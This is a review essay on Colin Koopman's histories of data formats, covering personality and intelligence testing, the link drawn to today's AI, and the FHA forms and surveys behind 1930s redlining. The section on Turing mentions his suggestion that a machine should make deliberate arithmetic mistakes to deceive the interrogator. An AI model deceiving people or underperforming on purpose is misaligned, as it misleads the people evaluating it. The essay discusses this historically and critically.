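### What the tests left out

In the Anthropology Book Forum, Lenhard criticizes this chapter mainly for giving a history of the tests without their politics. He wants to know what the tests did not measure, what any claim to objectivity rested on, and how the testers' assumptions affected the results.

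In the salesman question, a student who thanks the financier may be submissive or may need the commission, and the key gives him the same score either way. The weights also came entirely from male college students. If an employer had used them on women or factory workers, he would have judged those people by how college men answered.

Some employers used personality tests in ways that could do harm, such as screening out Communists and union sympathizers or picking "henpecked husbands" who they thought would submit to a boss. But in 1942 Reader's Digest praised the Humm-Wadsworth Temperament Scale, designed by a psychologist and a gas company executive, as a "people-sorting instrument" that would keep workers happy and raise production.

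Other historians have examined the politics more closely. Davidson (2020) follows American personality testing through army camps, university laboratories and advertisers' offices, and considers the sexual and gender norms involved. *Sordid Genealogies* connects the statistical study of traits with eugenics, the movement to control human breeding, and follows its methods through to Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used personality data to target voters in the 2016 US election.

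Koopman argues that formats are political in themselves, so he needs to show what difference the questions and scoring keys made to the people who took the tests. On Lenhard's account, he shows the effects of formats much better for house appraisals than for personality. Koopman could reply that he set out to explain a technique and that others had already described its abuses, but that wouldn't support his claim about formats.

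### Intelligence without morals

In *Artificing intelligence*, an article in *AI & Society*, Koopman (2025) writes about something that intelligence tests left out. He accepts that AI systems are intelligent but questions the assumption that intelligence alone will help solve ethical and political problems, when it might make them worse.

AI systems pass accepted tests of intelligence and yet produce biased and discriminatory results, which many people find contradictory. Koopman argues that the two are consistent because psychologists designed intelligence tests to measure intelligence separately from moral traits. He concentrates on Lewis Terman, a Stanford psychologist who had helped create the army tests and who promoted testing in schools in the 1920s. On Koopman's account, the wide use of such tests over the following decades made Alan Turing's work on machine intelligence viable in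 the 1950s, and the result is today's "amoral AI".

Terman calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplying by 100, so a ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. The child's honesty or kindness did not affect the score. In their paper, the Allports made a similar distinction within personality testing, counting intelligence as part of personality but treating "character" as a separate matter of ethics and law. They also criticized earlier researchers for rating people on superficial attributes such as truthfulness and loyalty.

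Terman still linked intelligence to morality in his own opinions, however. In *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1916), he wrote that all "feeble-minded" people were at least potential criminals. He left morality out of the test score but used the score to draw conclusions about people's morals. This fits Koopman's worry about treating intelligence as a guide to everything else, but it complicates the idea that testers simply lost interest in morality.

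The step from Terman to Turing is the weakest. In Turing's 1950 test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test has no standard questions, scoring key or norms. Turing's paper cites logicians, a neurosurgeon and Ada Lovelace, but no mental testers. He also worked in Britain, where schools had their own history of intelligence testing. Koopman claims only that mental tests created the conditions for Turing's idea to be viable, which could be true even if Turing never read Terman. But this claim is hard to check, since almost anything that made people comfortable with judging minds by performance would count as such a condition.

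Turing's test resembles Terman's in leaving morality out. A machine passes by deceiving the interrogator, and Turing suggested that it should make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid giving itself away. But the test may matter less to the history of AI than Koopman's argument requires. *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI* places it in a tradition of public spectacle and says that it was never meant as a rigorous test. *An introduction to the history of AI* rejects the idea that the field began with Turing in 1950 or at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956, and argues for several histories instead. Intelligence testing could well be one of these histories, but not necessarily the one that explains how AI systems behave now.

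More immediate causes usually explain an algorithm's errors better than the history of IQ does. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it underestimated how ill the Black patients were. The history of IQ does little to explain this error. Koopman's earlier work on formats explains it better, because the harm came from the developers' choice of what to record and predict.

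The history of testing is more useful for explaining why people expect too much of a high score. Even within intelligence, one ability can be a poor guide to another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, so a single scale describes it badly. There is even less reason to expect a system that does well on mathematics problems to treat people fairly.

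Koopman's worry about a mismatch between ability and morality doesn't mean Terman should have combined them in one score. A brilliant liar and an honest person of modest ability could then get the same number, which would hide the mismatch. AI developers now test for bias and dishonesty separately from ability, and they can find a system that is capable but untrustworthy only because they do so.

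## How did race become an entry in the valuation of houses?

Most people borrow to buy a house, so its price depends partly on whether lenders will accept it as security. In the 1920s American real estate brokers were turning appraisal into a profession, with its own textbooks and worksheets, and they held that appraisers should consider the race of the neighbours. By the late 1930s federal officials were also considering the neighbours' race when deciding which mortgages the government would insure. Historians call it redlining when lenders or insurers refuse mortgages because of the racial composition of a neighbourhood.

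This is the most detailed of Koopman's three histories. He returns to it in *The Political Theory of Data* (2021) to argue that the design of a form can be political in itself.

### From a textbook to a federal rating

In *The Appraisal of Real Estate* (1924), Frederick Babcock wrote that "residential values are affected by racial and religious factors" and proposed including them in a calculation. Just over ten years later he was chief underwriter of the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which Congress had created in 1934. The FHA insured mortgages from private lenders rather than lending money itself. In return, the lenders had to offer lower interest rates, longer terms and smaller down payments than borrowers could usually get.

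Babcock oversaw the Federal Housing Administration's (FHA's) first guide for deciding which loans to insure, according to America's Black Holocaust Museum's *The 1936 manual that enshrined racism in America's housing*. The FHA's *1936 Underwriting Manual* covers protecting neighbourhoods from "adverse influences", which included factories, "lower class occupancy" and "inharmonious racial groups". According to the manual, hills, ravines, a wide road or a college campus could help keep these out. In the 1938 edition, the FHA told its valuators to check whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived near a house and to predict how likely they were to move in. The American Social History Project's *A Government Guide to Redlining* reprints passages from that edition on the value of racial covenants, clauses in deeds that barred people of certain races from a property.

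The valuator recorded his judgement on Form 2015, where "Protection from Adverse Influences" was part of the rating of the location. The grid for commercial borrowers in the Federal Housing Administration's *Underwriting Manual* of 1938 shows how ratings of this kind worked. It had four features, with maximum scores of 15, 20, 30 and 35. An examiner marked each feature from 1 to 5, and each point of the mark earned a fifth of the maximum, so a borrower with four 3s scored 9 + 12 + 18 + 21 = 60 out of 100. High marks on some features could make up for a low mark on another. But if the examiner marked any feature "Reject", he had to recommend refusing the insurance, however well the borrower did on the other three.

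### The race of a household

Valuators could look up the racial composition of a block on a map or table, so they did not usually count the neighbours themselves. Other people had compiled these records by going from door to door. Koopman found the instructions for this work in *Technique for a Real Property Survey*, a 1935 manual from the FHA and the Works Progress Administration, a federal agency that gave jobs to the unemployed.

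The enumerator filled in a Form B for each dwelling, recording up to 29 items of information. Box N, "Race of Household", allowed only one of three answers: White, Negro or Other. If any member of the household other than a servant was not white, the enumerator had to record that person's race for the whole household.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a block has 20 households of four people each, and that four of the households each include one Black member who is not a servant. Black people are 4 of the 80 residents, or 5 per cent, but under this rule the enumerator codes 4 of the 20 households as Negro, so the block appears on the map as 20 per cent. The figure would be 5 per cent if the four lived together in one household, and zero if they were all live-in servants.

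Mixed households were probably too rare for the rule to change many real totals, but it suited what the FHA wanted to know. Homer Hoyt, the FHA's principal housing economist, wrote in 1939 that "even one nonwhite person" on a white block might start a period of transition (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, 2021). Koopman also points out that the form recorded the household's race but not anyone's occupation or education. An analyst could therefore compare blocks by race but could not test whether residents' jobs or schooling explained the differences.

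Fishback and colleagues confirm that the FHA used block-by-block surveys heavily. In January 1935 it published a study of Peoria, Illinois, with about 200 pages and 20 maps. FHA staff had tabulated all 1,167 blocks in the city to test whether such data would help them rate the risk of neighbourhoods, and they judged the data "of great value". By the end of the year, federal relief agencies had surveyed 152 cities.

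Baltimore is a problem for Koopman because it had no block-level data until 1940, yet the FHA avoided Black neighbourhoods there just as it did in Peoria. Fishback and colleagues suggest that underwriters used rents or something else in place of that data. Koopman calls formats the "technical starting points" for redlining, but in Baltimore the starting point cannot have been Box N. He could fairly reply that valuators there still had to fill in a location rating, which is also a format. But that would mean the door-to-door survey was useful to the FHA but not necessary for redlining.

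### Predictions that came true

Form 2015 contained an algorithm in Koopman's sense. He cites the sociologist Rose Helper, who argued in 1969, in one of the first critical studies of redlining, that appraisals could be self-fulfilling prophecies. An appraiser predicts that house prices will fall because Black families are moving in. Lenders then refuse loans in the area, so fewer people can afford to buy there and prices do fall. The next appraiser can cite the falling prices, and this process doesn't require anyone involved to think of himself as prejudiced.

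There is some direct evidence that lenders followed the FHA's judgments. In January 1937 a Baltimore lender wrote in the agency's magazine that when a house on a block got FHA insurance, this "gives us a gauge" for judging loans on other properties, and that several other local institutions did the same. But the prophecy was only partly self-fulfilling. Fishback and colleagues note that well before the FHA existed, prices tended to fall when neighbourhoods changed from white to Black, because of white hostility. They think the FHA probably made the decline worse.

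Koopman groups the effect of appraisals on house prices with Hacking's looping effect, since buyers and sellers came to share the appraisers' view of what a house was worth. But appraisals can also lower prices without looping. If nobody can get a mortgage on a street, its prices will fall even if every resident and buyer thinks the appraisers are wrong.

### Are formats political in themselves?

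Most writers on the politics of data study algorithms. Koopman gives two arguments for studying formats as well.

Koopman calls the first argument the dependent argument. Algorithms are political and need already formatted data, so their politics depends partly on the format. He cites the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, who titled a 1976 textbook *Algorithms + Data Structures = Programs* and wrote that the choice of data structure strongly affects which algorithm a programmer will use. The FHA's calculations also depended on pencils, so dependence alone proves little about the politics of formats. The argument also requires Wirth's point that the structure of data affects what people can do with it. Form B, for example, made some comparisons between blocks easy and others impossible.

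The second argument does not depend on what anyone later does with the data. Koopman compares formats to guns and nuclear reactors, which he considers political because they are so effective for certain purposes and so useless for others. Likewise, a list with two genders is good for little except assigning people one of them.

The comparison does not fit records of race very well, because people can use them to expose discrimination as well as to practise it. Fishback and colleagues had to look up borrowers' race in the census to show that the FHA excluded Black borrowers. Koopman says in a note that formatting is neither good nor bad in itself, although particular formats can have good or bad effects.

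His independent argument works better for the household rule in Box N. On the invented block, a civil rights group that used the survey to argue for fair lending would also find that 20 per cent of households were Black, and could not recover the 5 per cent. The distortion is in the data, whoever uses them. D'Cruz quotes Koopman's description of racial data as "doubly political", meaning that the way people turn race into data adds to the politics that race already has. The household rule is a clear case of this, unlike the mere presence of a box for race.

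### Who kept Black borrowers out?

Political theorists have mostly blamed the government for redlining, and Koopman gives several examples. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues for racial integration, emphasizes the FHA's refusal to insure mortgages in Black and mixed neighbourhoods. Jonathan Kaplan and Andrew Valls, who argue for reparations instead, call the federal government's role in lending "by far the most important factor". The journalist Ta-Nehisi Coates writes that federal housing policy "engineered the wealth gap".

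Koopman accepts that the government was responsible but thinks these accounts miss how the techniques worked and spread beyond any one agency. He says it cannot have been purely accidental that the techniques appeared just as lynching was becoming an embarrassment, though he offers little evidence for this except the timing. Lenhard, however, argues in the Anthropology Book Forum that Koopman should have examined the state's role more explicitly.

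The best-known evidence against the government is a set of maps from a different agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC). Congress created the HOLC in 1933 to refinance the mortgages of people who had fallen behind during the Depression. The agency later graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities and coloured those with the lowest grade red, including nearly all Black neighbourhoods. The historian Kenneth Jackson drew attention to these maps in the 1980s, and many scholars came to believe that the maps had guided both agencies and private lenders.

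Fishback and colleagues tested this with more than 16,000 loans in three cities. The FHA had destroyed its records of where it insured loans, so the researchers collected mortgages from county land records, located each house on the HOLC's map and looked up the borrowers in the census.

| City | Black share of homeowners, 1930 | Black share of HOLC borrowers | FHA-insured loans found | Of these, known to be to Black borrowers |
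|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 4% | about 10% | 3,540 | 25 |
| Peoria | 1.5% | 1.3% | 556 | 0 |
| Greensboro | 22.9% | 21.5% | 238 | 1 |

They could match only 66 to 78 per cent of the FHA borrowers to the census, so the last column may be slightly too low, but this is far too small an error to explain the difference between the agencies. The dates also count against the older view. The HOLC had made 90 per cent of its loans before it began mapping in 1935. The FHA was insuring loans by that spring, at least two years before the HOLC finished its final maps of these cities, and its pattern of lending hardly changed afterwards.

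The exceptions in Baltimore show that the FHA would occasionally insure Black homeowners if they were prosperous and lived apart from white ones. Eleven of the 25 Black borrowers lived in Morgan Park, a well-off suburb next to a Black college. Its covenants barred white residents, a stream bordered it on three sides, and no streets connected it to the neighbourhood on the fourth.

A study published in *Nature* in July 2026 found a similar pattern in more than 100,000 loans across 38 states. Hamm (2026), in *Exclusionary federal mortgage lending widened racial wealth gap in the US*, reports that Black borrowers received 2 per cent of FHA loans between 1935 and 1947, when Black people were 10 per cent of the population. Foreign-born borrowers received loans about in proportion to their share of the population. Comparing loan shares with population shares makes the FHA look more unusual than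 it was, because Black families got few mortgages from any lender. Fishback and colleagues cite the 1940 housing census, in which Black borrowers had 4.5 per cent of HOLC loans and 2.5 per cent of loans from all other lenders.

Some researchers still think that the HOLC's maps did serious damage. Economists at the Chicago Fed found that the maps reduced home ownership and house values for decades. If so, somebody who made lending decisions must have used them, but the HOLC's policy was to keep them from private lenders. Reaves, Newton and colleagues (2026) argue in *How the Federal Home Loan Bank Board Shared Home Owners Loan Corporation Maps with Private Industry* that the HOLC's parent body shared them anyway. Fishback and colleagues had considered the earlier evidence for this extremely weak.

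Chicago is the only city for which comparable HOLC and FHA maps survive, and the two agencies gave 60 to 80 per cent of it the same grade. A study that finds worse outcomes on the red side of an HOLC line could therefore be partly measuring the effect of FHA ratings. The HOLC's mapmakers were also mostly recording differences that already existed. In *HOLC Maps*, Fishback and three co-authors estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 per cent of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-graded zones.

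Koopman says in a note that all the literature on pre-1948 redlining relies on Jackson's 1985 history. This is overstated, since Fishback and colleagues revive an older line of work, going back to Robert Weaver in 1948, that gave the FHA the leading role. Koopman's own account has the weakness he notices in others. He treats the HOLC and the FHA as partners in redlining. According to Lenhard's summary, his book also says that the HOLC was drawing redlined maps in 1933, two years before its mapping project began.

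The newer research supports the rest of his history fairly well. The FHA's manual and surveys, which are his main evidence, now look more important than the maps. His emphasis on private appraisers also holds up. *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (Brown, 2023) quotes the historian Robert Gioielli's worry that blaming federal mapmakers hides the local businesses that supported segregation. Congress never told the HOLC or the FHA to rate neighbourhoods by race, and Babcock and Hoyt both brought the idea from the real estate industry.

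However, the evidence suggests that institutions mattered more than formats. The leaders of savings and loan associations, which had been the main source of long-term mortgages, shared the FHA's beliefs about race and property values. But when they thought a neighbourhood was risky, they asked for a larger down payment or a shorter loan, and they kept lending in places the FHA avoided. The FHA had a legal duty to insure only "economically sound" loans, and its officials took this to mean refusing to insure any loans in such places. Recording race made this policy easier to carry out but did not determine it.

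### Recording race for other purposes

*From Galton's Pride to Du Bois's Pursuit* (Koopman, 2023) compares two earlier data collectors with opposite aims. In 1884, Francis Galton, the English statistician who founded eugenics, published *Record of Family Faculties*, a book of blank forms. Readers were to fill in each ancestor's height, hair colour, temperament, "mental powers and energy" and illnesses, and Galton offered £500 in prizes for the best entries. He wanted to show that people inherit their abilities, and he treated birthplace and residence as partial indications of race.

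The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois also used printed forms, for a survey of Black Philadelphians that he published in 1899. But he asked about social conditions and education, including whether people could read and write. The next year he showed charts at the Paris Exposition, including one that compared illiteracy among Black Americans with illiteracy in nine European countries. It was less common among Black Americans than among Romanians, Serbians or Russians, and only slightly more common than among Hungarians. Anyone who blamed illiteracy on race then had to explain why it varied so much among Europeans.

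Koopman distinguishes pursuing equality *with* data, by using statistics to expose an injustice, from pursuing it *within* data, by designing records so that they do not build the injustice in. The Paris chart does the first, and Du Bois's questionnaires are closer to the second. Du Bois kept the category of race but also recorded schooling and circumstances, so that readers could see how far these explained the differences between groups. The designers of Form B left that information out.

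### From history to design

In *Data Equals* (2025), Koopman turns this distinction into a general demand. He argues that equal treatment requires what he calls "equitable entry" as well as "fair processing", because people's data may already place them unequally when an algorithm applies the same rule to everyone. He gave the example of a mortgage algorithm in his interview with Marchese, *Your Data Is Diminishing Your Freedom*. If a lender asks every applicant for the same down payment, an applicant whose grandparents could not get an FHA loan in 1938 may well have less family money to meet it.

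The book's main case studies come from education. Some teaching software adapts its lessons to each student using a "learner model", a record of the student's traits and past results. Koopman examines the fields in these records and finds that they treat every student as a separate unit. If two students solve a problem together, for instance, these records have no natural place for their joint work. The records also rely on earlier grades and test scores, so a student from a poor school may get easier work and fall further behind. Koopman would prefer software that records and supports collaboration.

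Botes (2026), in *Becoming Data Equals*, finds this diagnosis original and convincing but thinks the proposals are less developed. Many classrooms need both individual help and group work, and Koopman gives few practical criteria for building or judging a more equal system. Botes asks how anyone could distinguish such a system from ordinary surveillance that a company had relabelled as collaborative. The history of redlining suggests that a list of permitted and forbidden fields would not be enough, since Du Bois and the FHA both recorded race.
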